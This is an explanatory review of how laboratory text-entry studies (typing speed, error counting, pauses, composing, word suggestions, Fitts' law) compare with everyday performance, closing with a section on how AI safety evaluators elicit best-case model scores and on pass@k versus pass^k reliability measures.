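The gap between laboratory and everyday typing speeds also depends on which laboratory figure is used, and credible figures can give either a large gap or a small one. Palin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shiri Azenkot and Shumin Zhai in which people typing with two thumbs averaged 50 WPM. Everyday typing is 13 WPM slower than that.

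Buschek and colleagues also calculated a best-case typing speed from their field data. They divided the length of each accepted suggestion by the time since the previous key press, which gave 75.6 WPM. They presented this as the speed people could have reached if the suggestions had always included the next word they wanted. In practice, people accepted one suggestion for every 63 key presses. The figure is probably too high even for the hypothetical case, because the calculation counts the whole word as entered by the suggestion, including any letters the person had already typed.

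In the online test, volunteers who used suggestions and no other aid averaged 32.8 WPM, slightly less than those who used no aids. This doesn't show that suggestions slow people down, because slow typists may be more inclined to use them. But it would be hard to guess from the best case of 75.6 WPM that people who use suggestions are, if anything, slower than other people.

### How much depends on pauses

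Everyday typing was about half as fast in another field study. In *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour* (Komninos, Dunlop and colleagues, 2018), 12 people used a research keyboard on their own phones for 28 days. They averaged 17.5 WPM when writing messages, emails and social media posts.

The researchers suggest that their participants typed slowly to avoid mistakes, and that Buschek and colleagues got a higher figure partly because they included every kind of app. The second explanation can't account for much, because 83% of the key presses in Buschek's study were in messaging apps. Pauses are a more likely explanation. In the 12-person study, a typing session lasted from when the keyboard appeared on the screen until it disappeared. The average session had 34 key presses and lasted 21 seconds, or about 620 milliseconds per press. In a later paper on what appear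 to be the same 12 people, the average time between key presses was 412 milliseconds, after the researchers had removed extreme values. At that pace, 34 presses would take 14 seconds, so people presumably spent the other seven thinking, rereading or looking up from the phone.

Pauses matter even more in the study that compares the two settings most directly. In *Investigating Laboratory and Everyday Typing Performance of Blind Users*, Nicolau, Montague and colleagues (2016) followed five blind people who had never used a touchscreen with a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of the screen. To type, they slid a finger across the keyboard while the phone read out the keys, and lifted it when they reached the one they wanted. They all received the same model of phone and used it in daily life for 12 weeks. For the first eight weeks, they also had a weekly laboratory session, in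 which they spent 20 minutes copying sentences that the phone read aloud. Of the comparisons so far, only this one kept the people, the phone and the keyboard the same in both settings.

In the eighth week, participants averaged 4.0 words per minute in the laboratory and about 5.4 in daily life. Over the whole study they were about 1.5 times faster in daily life, and they left 2.5 times as many errors uncorrected. Laboratory tests therefore don't always overstate typing speed. The copying task may have slowed participants, because they had to remember a sentence they had just heard. They spent about as long finding each key in both settings, but the time between one key press and the search for the next averaged 1,060 milliseconds in the laboratory and 592 milliseconds in daily life.

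The result depends on how the researchers divided the field data. They started a new stretch of text whenever someone paused for unusually long compared with that person's own laboratory typing. The stretches averaged only 1.5 words, and the researchers did not count the time between them, so the everyday speed is a speed for short bursts. In the laboratory, each sentence had five words and was timed from beginning to end.

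Nicolau and colleagues also recorded how many characters each person entered on the phone each week and how many minutes they spent typing. In the eighth week, the five people together entered 3,429 characters in 312 minutes, or 2.2 WPM. They were therefore faster in daily life than in the laboratory when long pauses are excluded, but little more than half as fast when pauses are included. The speed without long pauses better reflects how well they had learned the keyboard, while the slower figure gives a better estimate of how long a message will take to write.

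Everyday data can also include typing by someone other than the participant, which is unlikely in a laboratory. One participant's speed jumped from 4 to 25 WPM, without the usual sliding across the keys. The researchers concluded that a sighted person had borrowed the phone and deleted those entries. With five participants, one person can also have a large influence on the results. More than half of the 2,122 stretches of text came from one woman, although the statistical analysis allowed for differences between people.

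This study is also a small test of whether improvement in the laboratory predicts improvement in daily life. From the first week to the eighth, speed rose by 2.4 WPM in the laboratory, which is close to the rise of about 2.2 WPM in daily life. The laboratory's percentage gain, however, would have been a forecast twice too high, because people started at only 1.6 WPM in the laboratory and at 3.2 WPM in daily life. Their speed therefore rose by 150% in the laboratory and by about 70% in daily life.

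### Counting errors without knowing the intended text

Researchers measuring typing speed have to decide how to treat pauses. To measure accuracy outside a copying task, they also have to guess what the person meant to write, since deletions and odd spellings may be deliberate.

Evans and Wobbrock (2011), in *Input Observer*, tried to solve this for people typing on ordinary computers, with an eye to users whose movement is impaired. Their software had to make a series of guesses:

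- Someone who deletes part of a word is fixing a slip, as in changing "rin" to "run". Someone who deletes a whole word has had a change of mind, as in replacing "run" with "walk".
- A pause of more than 300 milliseconds means that the person is thinking or distracted, so the measurement stops there.
- A word in the software's dictionary is correct, and so is any word for which Google offers a definition.
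- For any other word, such as "freind", the intended word is whatever Google proposes instead, and the software counts the errors against that word.

Each rule fails some of the time. People sometimes delete a whole word because of one wrong letter. The limit for pauses was set by trial and error on a computer keyboard, and it would be useless on a phone, where someone typing at 36 WPM takes an average of 333 milliseconds per character. Many misspellings had definitions online, so the software counted them as correct.

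Evans and Wobbrock had tested the software only on themselves. The speeds it measured were within 5% of those from a standard copying test, and the error rates were within 2%. If they meant 2 percentage points, a program that never detected any errors would have done as well, because the copying test had found error rates below 2%.

Nicolau and colleagues adapted the method for blind typists and tested it on their laboratory sentences, where they knew the intended words. The program identified the intended word 68% of the time in the first week, when some sentences were almost unreadable, and 93% of the time in the eighth. Because it always picks a word close to what the person typed, it tends to undercount errors. In the eighth week it estimated the uncorrected error rate at 1.3%, when the true rate was 1.6%.

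That is accurate enough for laboratory sentences, which came from news articles. But in everyday messages, participants deliberately wrote words like "yeaaaah" and "noooo" and used abbreviations and slang. A spellchecker can treat such words as errors, and as large errors when the nearest dictionary word is several letters away.

The results offer some weak evidence of this. The spellchecker accepted almost the same share of words in the laboratory (87%) as in daily life (86%), yet the uncorrected error rate was 2.5 times as high in daily life. Nicolau and colleagues infer that each misspelled word contained more errors. They may be right, but we would also expect this pattern if some of the everyday "errors" were deliberate. The researchers reviewed by hand the words for which the spellchecker had no suggestion, which would catch some slang but not slang that resembles another word.

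Carelessness probably explains part of the difference too. The participants spent less time on corrections, relative to the amount they typed, in daily life than in the laboratory. No one knows how much of the factor of 2.5 is due to carelessness and how much to slang, so that factor is a poor estimate of how much less accurately people really type in daily life.

The same problem is more obvious in the 2018 study by Komninos and colleagues. An average session had 34 key presses, a fifth of them backspaces, and the spellchecker flagged about two words. If each backspace removed one character, about 20 characters remained, or roughly four words. Adults who described themselves as expert typists are unlikely to have misspelled half of the words they sent. The spellchecker could not offer a confident correction for most of the flagged words, which suggests that many were names, slang or something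 else missing from its dictionary. Others may have been real errors that people went back and fixed.

Buschek and colleagues reported no error rate because their privacy filter had discarded most of the text. The largest study of free typing described here therefore did not measure accuracy, and the two smaller ones could only estimate it with a spellchecker.

### Telling the laboratory from the field by machine

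Komninos and colleagues compared typing in the laboratory and in daily life without using WPM or error rates. They recorded four things about each key press: the time since the previous press, how long the finger stayed down, how far it slipped sideways, and how far it slipped up or down. Twenty students copied phrases in a laboratory. Two other groups, of 12 and 3 people, used the same keyboard in daily life for 28 days. The researchers then trained *classifiers*, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories, to tell laboratory sessions from field sessions, and the best ones reached 100% accuracy.

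That result is surprising because the typing was so similar. The average time between key presses was 433 milliseconds in the laboratory, which lies between the averages of the two field groups, 412 and 528. The times also varied widely within each group, so this measure alone could not have separated the sessions.

The phones might explain this result, since everyone in the laboratory used the same Nexus 5 while people in the field used their own phones. The researchers measured finger slips in pixels, and a one-millimetre slip covers about 12 pixels on a screen with 300 pixels per inch but about 18 on a screen with 450. Phones may also differ in when they register a finger landing or lifting. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise the Nexus 5 rather than the laboratory. It could also learn to recognise the people, since no one took part in both settings.

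Researchers can check whether differences between phones explain their results. When Buschek and colleagues tested whether software could recognise individuals by their typing, they adjusted touch positions for screen size. They then repeated the analysis with eight people whose screens were the same size, and again with three who had the same model of phone. The software could still tell them apart. Komninos and colleagues made no comparable check, so differences between phones remain a possible explanation for their results.

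A more basic problem with the 100% is that every test session came from the field, so a program that always answered "field" would have scored the same. The researchers trained each classifier on laboratory sessions and sessions from one field group, then tested it on the other field group.

The scores suggest that the classifier was not telling the two kinds of session apart. In one set of 15 runs, it scored 100% in 13 and 0% in the other two, when it labelled all 542 field sessions as laboratory sessions. It therefore gave every session the same answer within each run. In a further test, the researchers trained a classifier on field sessions alone and measured how many field sessions it could identify. They called its perfect score "even more astounding", but its training data contained no other label for it to learn.

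Laboratory and everyday typing may well differ in ways that a machine could detect, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. To show it, the researchers would have to include laboratory sessions in the test, and preferably lend everyone the same phone in both settings. The experiment also does not show how large a difference would be or whether it would make anyone slower.

### From one setting to the other

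For people typing with two thumbs, speed in the laboratory roughly predicts speed in daily life, excluding pauses. The two speeds may differ by a few WPM in either direction, and pauses can easily affect everyday speed by more than that. Laboratory accuracy is a poor guide to everyday accuracy. The one study that measured uncorrected errors in both settings with the same people found a large difference, but the researchers could not be sure which apparent errors in everyday typing were real.

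The ranking of typing methods is more consistent across studies than the speeds themselves, at least when the differences are large. The table shows average speeds for three ways of typing, from Azenkot and Zhai's laboratory experiment, the online copying test and the field study by Buschek and colleagues. For one-handed typing, the last two columns show speeds for the right hand.

| Way of typing | Laboratory (WPM) | Online copying (WPM) | Everyday use (WPM) |
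|---|---|---|---|
| Two thumbs | 50.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| One thumb | 36.3 | 30.2 | 25.3 |
| One index finger | 33.8 | 26.7 | 24.4 |

The typing methods rank in the same order each time, although the speeds differ a great deal. Two thumbs are 26 to 45% faster than one, so the size of the advantage is also roughly similar. The difference between thumb and index finger is much less certain, because in everyday use it is only 0.9 WPM, well within the uncertainty of the data. People also choose how they hold their phones, and those who use two thumbs may be faster typists anyway.

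The ranking of typing methods can change with the situation. Reyal and colleagues found that tapping with two thumbs worked particularly well when people could concentrate on typing, as did gesture typing with one thumb when they were on the move. Someone holding a rail on a bus has only one thumb free, so a test of seated people using both thumbs could lead to the wrong choice of keyboard. People who had both methods available tended to switch from tapping to gesture typing.

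Reyal's doctoral thesis, *Investigation of keyboard and speech based text entry*, added two studies of dictation, one in the laboratory and one with prompts during the day. People averaged 49 to 59 words per minute by voice, compared with 24 to 41 on the keyboards. Speech left more errors, at 3.0 to 5.8% of characters compared with 0.9 to 3.6% for typing.

People still preferred to type in public. They were uncomfortable speaking to their phones in front of others, background noise interfered with recognition, and a slow network delayed the result. Measuring WPM in a quiet room would not reveal the discomfort, which is enough to make a passenger type if they don't want the whole bus to hear the message.

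## Why everyday performance departs from the laboratory figure

Writing a message on a bus differs in many ways from copying phrases in a quiet room, and a field study measures only the combined effect of those differences. To separate the causes, researchers have mostly used laboratory experiments that change one condition at a time, although the best evidence on hesitation comes from ordinary computer use.

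### Two million mouse movements

*Fitts' Law in the Wild* (Chapuis, Blanch and Beaudouin-Lafon, 2007) tested whether Fitts' law, which predicts pointing time from a target's distance and size, holds outside the laboratory. In a laboratory test, a single target appears and the participant clicks on it as fast as possible, whereas people at work first have to decide what to click on and find it.

The researchers ran logging software on the computers of 24 expert users for several weeks to several months and recorded over 2 million pointer movements. They knew the size and position of the target for 22% of these movements, because the user had clicked on something like a button or a menu item. They left out clicks in a page of text because the user was probably aiming at one letter, but the software had recorded only the whole text area.

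They also defined each movement as starting after the last time the pointer had stood still for more than 300 ms before the click, ignoring stops within 10 pixels of the click. Any hesitation on the target therefore counted as part of the movement. If someone reaches a "delete" button in 0.7 seconds and then thinks for 2 seconds before clicking, the movement is recorded as taking 2.7 seconds.

After dropping the 1% of movements that took 5 seconds or more, the researchers sorted the rest by difficulty into 100 groups of equal size and averaged the times in each group. The averages fitted this line closely:

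time = 686 + 164 × ID ms

Here ID, the index of difficulty, is the number of bits that Fitts' law assigns to the target. They then kept only movements that were nearly straight, had fewer than three pauses and ended with a rest of less than 300 ms before the click. For these the line was

time = 243 + 157 × ID ms

which is close to what laboratory experiments usually find.

A target seven times as far away as it is wide has an ID of 3. For this target, the first line gives 686 + 492 = 1,178 ms and the second gives 243 + 471 = 714 ms. The constant accounts for 443 ms of the 464 ms difference, and the slope for only 21 ms. Ordinary use therefore added nearly half a second to each movement, whatever the target, but hardly changed the extra time that a harder target takes.

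For the same target, keeping only straight movements lowers the time from 1,178 to 882 ms. Adding the limit on pauses lowers it to 841 ms, and adding the limit on resting before the click lowers it to 714 ms. The size of each reduction depends on the order in which the researchers applied the limits, because people also paused for longer during crooked movements. Some crooked paths came from users who had lost sight of the pointer and were shaking the mouse to find it.

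Chapuis and colleagues suggest three reasons for the extra time. Nobody had told the users to hurry, phone calls and conversations interrupted them, and they had to choose, search and double-check. Users took 169 ms longer to click on a window's buttons, such as the one that closes it, than on its title bar, even after the researchers allowed for the targets' size, shape and distance. This is the clearest sign of double-checking, and most of the delay came while the pointer was already resting on the button. Closing a window by mistake is more trouble than moving it by mistake, so people probably paused to check before clicking.

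The match with laboratory values is partly a result of how the data were selected. Movement time includes the pause before the click, so excluding long pauses necessarily lowers the average. The slope is better evidence, because the selection did not guarantee that it would stay near 160 ms per bit. The study also can't compare accuracy in the two settings, because it counted whatever the user clicked on as the target and so recorded no misses.

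The law predicts averages much better than single movements. It accounts for 98% of the variation among the 100 group averages but only about 12% of the variation among individual movements. Adding a measure of how crooked each path was raises the 12% to 30%, but users have to finish a movement before anyone can measure its path.

For a designer, the laboratory result is a good guide to how many milliseconds a change will save, but it overstates the percentage saved. If a larger button lowers the ID from 3 to 2, it saves 157 ms on quick, straight movements and 164 ms on ordinary ones. That is 22% of the movement time for the quick, straight movements but only 14% for the ordinary ones. The mouse was faster than the touchpad in everyday use, but its advantage shrank as paths became less straight, presumably because a good mouse can't help someone who is still deciding where to go.

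### Instructions and pay

People told to type both quickly and accurately choose their own balance between speed and accuracy. In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020), all participants did the same copying test, but afterwards 60% said they had typed as fast as possible and 40% said they had been as careful as possible.

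Pay can also affect how typists balance speed and accuracy. Clarkson and colleagues paid the people they trained on miniature keyboards according to speed multiplied by accuracy, so 60 WPM with 93% accuracy earned about the same as 57 WPM with 98%, despite more than three times the error rate. Clawson (2012) reports in *On-the-Go Text Entry* that accuracy in that study fell from 95.1% to 93.0% as the typists became faster. The payment may have encouraged this, but people also tend to make more mistakes because they are typing faster.

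In daily life, the balance between speed and accuracy depends on the message, since a misspelling can do more harm in a job application than in a note to a friend. Dislike of errors slows people's typing even when the software could fix the errors. *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed on Mobile Keyboards with Autocorrect* (Banovic, Sethapakdi and colleagues, 2019) models how typing speed depends on this dislike and recommends keyboards that make people less afraid of mistakes.

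Laboratory instructions could make people either faster or more careful than they are at home. The blind typists Nicolau and colleagues followed spent relatively less time on corrections in daily life, while Komninos and colleagues suspected their participants of typing slowly to avoid mistakes. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because these field studies changed much more than the instructions.

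### Typing under a table and on foot

Clawson, Lyons and colleagues, in *The Impacts of Limited Visual Feedback on Mobile Text Entry* (2005), tested how people type when they can't look at the keys, such as under the table during a meeting. Eight people who had already practised on a miniature keyboard for ten hours copied phrases in three conditions: with everything visible, with the keyboard held under a desk, and with the keyboard under the desk and the screen showing only a moving cursor instead of the letters.

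According to Clawson's thesis, typists who could see everything averaged 54.0 WPM in the first session, while those with hidden hands averaged 40.6. By the fifth session, the speeds were 57.9 and 46.9 WPM, and accuracy was 94.6% and 85.2%. Hiding the letters on the screen as well made no significant difference. The typists had learned to type by looking at their thumbs, so they had to relearn part of the skill when their hands were hidden. Few people practise typing without seeing their hands for the 200 minutes these typists did, so the first session, in which hiding the hands reduced speed by about 13 WPM, is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

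The loss also depends on the keyboard. The same research group had studied the Twiddler, a one-handed keyboard on which people type by pressing several keys at once. Its keys face away from the user, so people learn to type without looking at them. When the researchers hid the text on the screen, none of the five practised users became noticeably slower, and one sped up from 64.2 to 67.7 WPM.

The ranking of the two keyboards changes when typists can't see. When they could see, the miniature keyboard was faster, at about 60 WPM compared with 47 for the Twiddler. In the hidden conditions, Clawson and colleagues report 45.8 WPM with 85.6% accuracy for the miniature keyboard and 47.3 WPM with 93.9% accuracy for the Twiddler. The difference in speed is too small to mean much, but the difference in accuracy is large. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Twiddler users were different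 people and had practised for about 25 hours. Still, a buyer who often types without looking could easily choose the wrong keyboard by relying on the ordinary laboratory figures.

Walking has a smaller effect. Clawson trained 36 people for five hours on a phone with a miniature keyboard, then had them type for 100 minutes each while sitting, standing and walking. The walkers followed a 25-metre track marked by flags hung from the ceiling, which kept them from looking down the whole time. They averaged 52.5 WPM, compared with 56.8 when sitting and 56.6 when standing. Accuracy was about 95% in all three conditions.

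The loss would probably be larger than 4 WPM, or 8%, on a real street. The walkers had no traffic to watch, and they typed ready-made phrases on physical keys that a thumb can feel. They could also slow down or stop whenever they liked, and averaged only about 2.7 km/h, roughly half the normal walking pace. Some of the slowdown from doing two things at once may therefore have been in their walking rather than their typing.

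### Practice

The training study by Clarkson and colleagues is the simplest test of the effect of practice, because only the amount of practice changed. Typing speed was about 32 WPM after the first session and about 60 WPM after the last, so the laboratory figure depends on when it is measured.

Ordinary phone users mostly type at close to the lower figure. Participants averaged 33 WPM on their own phones in the copying test by Alharbi and colleagues, and 36 WPM in the much larger online test by Palin and colleagues. Lack of practice time can't fully explain the gap, since most of these people must have typed on phones for much longer than seven hours. But they had not practised in 20-minute blocks, with their speed shown after every phrase and their pay depending on it. The comparison is less certain because they also typed on glass rather than physical keys.

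The trained volunteers were unusually fast typists, averaging 81 WPM on a full-sized keyboard before the first session. In the last session, full-sized typing speed accounted for 57% of the variation in their thumb-typing speed. Some of their final speed is thus due to the choice of volunteers, and slower desktop typists might not have reached it with the same training.

### Copying and composing

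Practice and attention affect how well people enter text they already have in mind. In everyday use, people also have to think of what to write, which is usually a message. Li and Myers, in *A Need-finding Study for Understanding Text Entry in Smartphone App Usage*, followed 17 phone users and found that 80% of the text these users entered went into communication apps.

In *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2014) compared copying text with composing it. They had 181 people use their own full-sized keyboards for five tasks, with ten short texts in each. One task was to copy sentences from real emails. In the others, participants wrote their own texts, such as a reply to "Wanna go to the park?" or a message telling a friend at the airport that their bags had not arrived.

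| Task | Speed (WPM) | Longest pause while typing (s) | Time before typing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence | 59 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Reply to a message | 50 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Invent a message | 48 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Write as if unable to speak | 44 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Write for a given situation | 38 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

When people composed a message, they typed 19% more slowly than when they copied one. They paused for longer and pressed backspace almost three times as often for each character of finished text.

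The speeds in the table leave out the time before the first key press, when people were reading the sentence or thinking of something to say. If we add that time, using the average length of the texts, copying falls from 59 to about 45 WPM and inventing a message falls from 48 to about 27. Composing is therefore 19% slower than copying if timing starts at the first key press, and about 39% slower if it includes the time before.

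In a second experiment, Vertanen and Kristensson tried to get people to do their thinking before they typed, by telling half of the participants to think carefully about their message first. This half typed at 41 WPM and the other half at 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The instruction did not shorten their pauses either. People may think of the rest of a sentence while they are typing it, or the instruction may have made them more careful in general.

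Composing hardly slowed people's typing when the keyboard was slow to use. In a third experiment, 50 people used a mouse to click on the letters of an on-screen keyboard with an unfamiliar layout. They copied text at 8.8 WPM and composed it at 8.5, not a significant difference. At that speed, people can think of the next word while looking for the next letter. Participants still produced 14% less text in ten minutes when composing, because they took longer to get started.

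A copying test may be quite accurate for a slow keyboard but greatly overestimate everyday speed on a fast one, because the faster the keyboard, the more often the typist has to stop and think about what to write. Two keyboards would then differ less in ordinary writing than in the test, even if both were tested fairly.

### When thought is the limit

Kristensson and Vertanen (2014), in *The Inviscid Text Entry Rate and its Application as a Grand Goal*, asked how fast a keyboard needs to be. The *inviscid* entry rate, a term borrowed from fluids with no viscosity, is the speed at which the writer's thinking, rather than the keyboard, limits how quickly text appears. Making a keyboard faster beyond that point is of little use.

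They divide the time it takes to write something into two parts:

composing time = thinking time + typing time

Copying a memorable sentence takes only the time needed to type it. If composing a sentence takes much longer, this indicates that much of the composing time is spent thinking.

Suppose a person takes 50 seconds to write a 20-word message, spending 30 seconds thinking and 20 typing. This person would reach 60 WPM in a copying test but writes the message at only 24 WPM. If a new keyboard doubles the copying speed to 120 WPM, the typing takes 10 seconds and the whole message takes 40. The total time falls by a fifth, and the real writing speed rises from 24 to 30 WPM. Even if typing took no time, the 30 seconds of thinking would limit the writer to 40 WPM.

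Whether the example is realistic depends on whether we count the time before the first key press. Kristensson and Vertanen reanalysed data from 115 of the earlier participants, all living in the United States, who copied at 68 WPM and composed at 52. By the formula, typing took up 52/68, or 76%, of the time between the first and last key presses, so a keyboard twice as fast would save 38% of that time. But if we take the averages for all 181 participants and include the seven seconds before an invented message, typing takes up only about 47% of the time, and the saving falls to 23%, close to the fifth in the example.

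The actual saving could be smaller, because the formula assumes that people don't think and type at the same time. If they do, some of the time counted as typing is also spent thinking, and a faster keyboard won't remove it. Kristensson and Vertanen acknowledge that thinking and typing times may depend on each other.

One estimate puts the inviscid rate for phone messages at about 67 WPM. This is the average composing speed plus one standard deviation, so about 84% of people would compose more slowly even on a full-sized keyboard. The researchers admit that the choice of one standard deviation is somewhat arbitrary. The highest copying speeds they found in the literature were below this rate, at 60 WPM for physical thumb keyboards and 40 WPM for ordinary on-screen ones.

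One experiment found that people copied short phrases nearly 200% faster by speaking than by typing. In *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription*, Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020) later asked people to compose text as well as copy it. Speech was still faster for composing, but by less than for copying, as one would expect if thinking takes the same time with either method.

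However, speech left fewer errors than the keyboard when people composed text, but not when they copied it. A copying test would therefore have overstated one advantage of dictation and missed its advantage in accuracy.

### The cost of using help

Word suggestions save key presses only if the user looks at them, judges them and taps on one. Alharbi and colleagues measured both the key presses saved and the effort this took. They recruited 170 people online and analysed the results of the 150 who had followed the instructions. Participants copied 30 phrases on their own phones, with the researchers' suggestions replacing the phone's own.

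The word-prediction software offered the right word 94% of the time. Earlier research had estimated that prediction could save up to 45% of key presses, but participants picked only about two suggested words for every three phrases, which saved 3.43 characters per phrase, or roughly 11%. Picked words took 7.07 seconds on average, compared with 4.98 seconds for words in general, so using a suggestion seemed to add about two seconds. Participants also entered phrases significantly more slowly when they used suggestions.

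The two seconds are weaker evidence than they look. People mostly picked suggestions for longer words, seven letters on average, which take more time to type with or without suggestions. The times are also inconsistent with the rest of the results. Thirty phrases of about six words, at 5 seconds a word, would take 15 minutes, but the average participant finished the whole experiment in 9.

Other figures from the same study, however, indicate that picking a suggestion saves time. At 33 WPM, a character takes about 0.36 seconds to type. Each picked suggestion saved 5.2 characters, or about 1.9 seconds of typing, and people paused for only 0.97 seconds before picking it. By this estimate, a suggestion saves almost a second, although this leaves out the time people spend looking at suggestions they don't use. Someone who types at 60 WPM would need only about one second to type the same 5.2 characters,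 so the gain disappears.

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had people write captions for images. Word suggestions made people faster, but they helped fast typists less. The captions also became shorter and contained fewer words that the software had not predicted. A speed test doesn't measure these changes, though they matter to anyone who cares what the captions say. Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, still describe the mental processes behind the use of suggestions as poorly understood, and have built a simulated typist to study them.

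Automatic correction had no significant effect on speed in the study by Alharbi and colleagues. It was right 93% of the time, but participants needed 5.5 seconds to repair a wrong correction, and they left about a third of the wrong corrections in the text. Most of the problems came from names, and everyday writing is likely to cause more problems than copied phrases do. In the experiment by Vertanen and Kristensson, a large dictionary lacked 2.0% of the words that people copied and 9.7% of the words in the messages they invented.

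### Faster in daily life, or only counted differently

Some features of everyday use help people. After months of use, a phone has learned the names and phrases its owner types most. Fowler, Partridge and colleagues simulated this in *Effects of Language Modeling and its Personalization on Touchscreen Typing Performance* (2015), using the emails of 45 Enron employees. They scattered simulated taps around the centre of each key, as real thumbs do, and 38.4% of words came out wrong. Correction based on general English reduced this to 5.7%, and adding each person's earlier emails reduced it to 4.6%. A laboratory that lends everyone a new phone would miss that last improvement. The simulated typists never misspelled a word or hit the space bar by mistake, though, so real people would have higher error rates.

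People can also make typing easier by choosing what to write. Gaines, Kristensson and Vertanen (2021), in *Enhancing the Composition Task in Text Entry Studies*, asked 16 people to compose messages on a smartwatch. They typed at 24.7 words per minute when writing messages they expected the watch to recognise correctly, and at 19.7 when trying to write messages that would cause errors. Outside an experiment, someone with a poor keyboard may write "ok see you there" instead of naming the restaurant. That raises the measured speed, but the message leaves out information the friend may need.

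The same study shows that an error rate can depend on whether the people counting errors know what the participants meant to write. For the easy messages, the rate was 3.7% when the researchers compared the text with what the participants said they had meant, and 2.7% when outside judges had to guess the intended text of the same messages.

Hesitation, divided attention, a lack of intensive practice and the need to think of words lower everyday speed, and typing without looking also lowers accuracy. The freedom to choose easy words and software adapted to its owner's vocabulary raise performance. Instructions and word suggestions can raise or lower it, depending on the person and the message. Decisions about when to start the clock, which pauses to leave out and which spellings to count as mistakes change the published figure but not the time it takes to write a message.

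## How AI evaluations obtain best-case scores

Keyboard testers control the test conditions but don't change the keyboard. AI testers can also change the system they are testing, so the score depends partly on how much work they put into eliciting its best performance.

### From a simple request to an elicited score

The simplest way to test whether a language model can fix a bug in a booking program is to paste the program into a chat window, ask for a fix and mark the first answer. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes several ways to get better results from the model.

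The tester might begin by improving the prompt, for example by asking the model to list possible causes of a problem before it changes anything. An ordinary user could write the same prompt but probably won't know that it works better. The tester can learn which prompts work better by trying many versions on practice tasks. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommends keeping the practice tasks separate from those in the final test. Otherwise the tester might choose a prompt that works well on the test tasks but on few others.

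Evaluators can also give the model tools. AISI's examples include internet access and a command line, which lets the model run other programs. The model can then run the booking program, see where it fails and check its repair. Many people who use AI products for programming have such tools, but someone who pastes code into a basic chat window doesn't, and an employee may not be allowed to connect the model to the company's systems.

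A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. For a programming fault, the scaffold might make the model reproduce the fault, propose a repair, run the program again and start over if the fault remains. Some scaffolds have several copies of the model criticise one another's output. A programmer could build a better scaffold, but most people use the one that comes with the product they bought.

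The tester also decides how much computing time the model may use. METR recommends a budget of at least twice what a person would cost. If a programmer would need ten hours at $100 an hour, the model would get at least $2,000 worth of computing. A user could buy that much, but would usually have no reason to pay more for the model than for the programmer.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on chosen examples, in this case faulty programs with their repairs. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. But it requires either the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, or a fine-tuning service from the developer. Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Ordinary users can't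 get that version, and very few of them fine-tune models.

Finally, the tester can let the model produce several repairs and keep the best. Users can also ask for more repairs, but some can't tell which one is best.

### What a determined user could obtain

Safety evaluators seek best-case scores to account for what skilled and patient users could get from a model. AISI calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". METR considers elicitation inadequate if another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the score.

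OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, rates Astra's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explains that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This claim describes what Astra can do when capable people use it, and it would be true even if most users never asked it for help with cybersecurity.

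Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of the same model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block dangerous requests in areas such as biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for vetted organisations. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn about the model's underlying capabilities, including for assessments of catastrophic risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It tested Fable to learn what the general public would experience.

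The best case depends on the attacker. AISI points out that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. METR's protocol also covers someone who steals the weights and fine-tunes the model for a harmful task. A score obtained with prompts alone would give some indication of what a patient lone amateur with a subscription could do, but it could badly underestimate what an attacker with the weights could do.

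### One success in five, or five in a row

When a model tries each task several times, testers can report how often at least one attempt succeeds or how often all of them do. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is called *pass@k*. The chance that all *k* succeed is written *pass^k*. For a system that succeeds 80% of the time, the two are very different:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
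|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.8 | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 1 − 0.2⁵ | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 0.8⁵ | 33% |

The calculation assumes that the system has an 80% chance on every task and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Another system might always solve 80 tasks out of 100 and never solve the other 20. It would also average 80%, but repeated attempts would give the same results, so all three measures would be 80%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those that an agent solves every time, sometimes or never.

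In practice, testers don't know the true success rate. They run the system *n* times on a task, count *c* successes and estimate both measures as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*.

Suppose 8 of 10 attempts succeed and *k* is 2. The 10 attempts form 45 possible pairs. Both attempts fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%. Both succeed in 28 pairs, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. These estimates are close to the true values for a system that succeeds on 80% of attempts, which are 96% and 64%.

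The estimates become unreliable when *k* is nearly as large as *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a system for testing AI agents in simulated conversations, gives the example of 8 successes in 10 attempts with *k* = 8. The formulas then give 100% for pass@8 and 2.2% for pass^8. *AgentWorld* describes the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

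The formula's results would average 17% over many sets of ten attempts, which is correct. But a single set of ten can only give 0% (fewer than eight successes), 2.2% (eight), 20% (nine) or 100% (ten). A good estimate of the chance of eight successes in a row therefore requires many more than ten attempts, or an average over many tasks.

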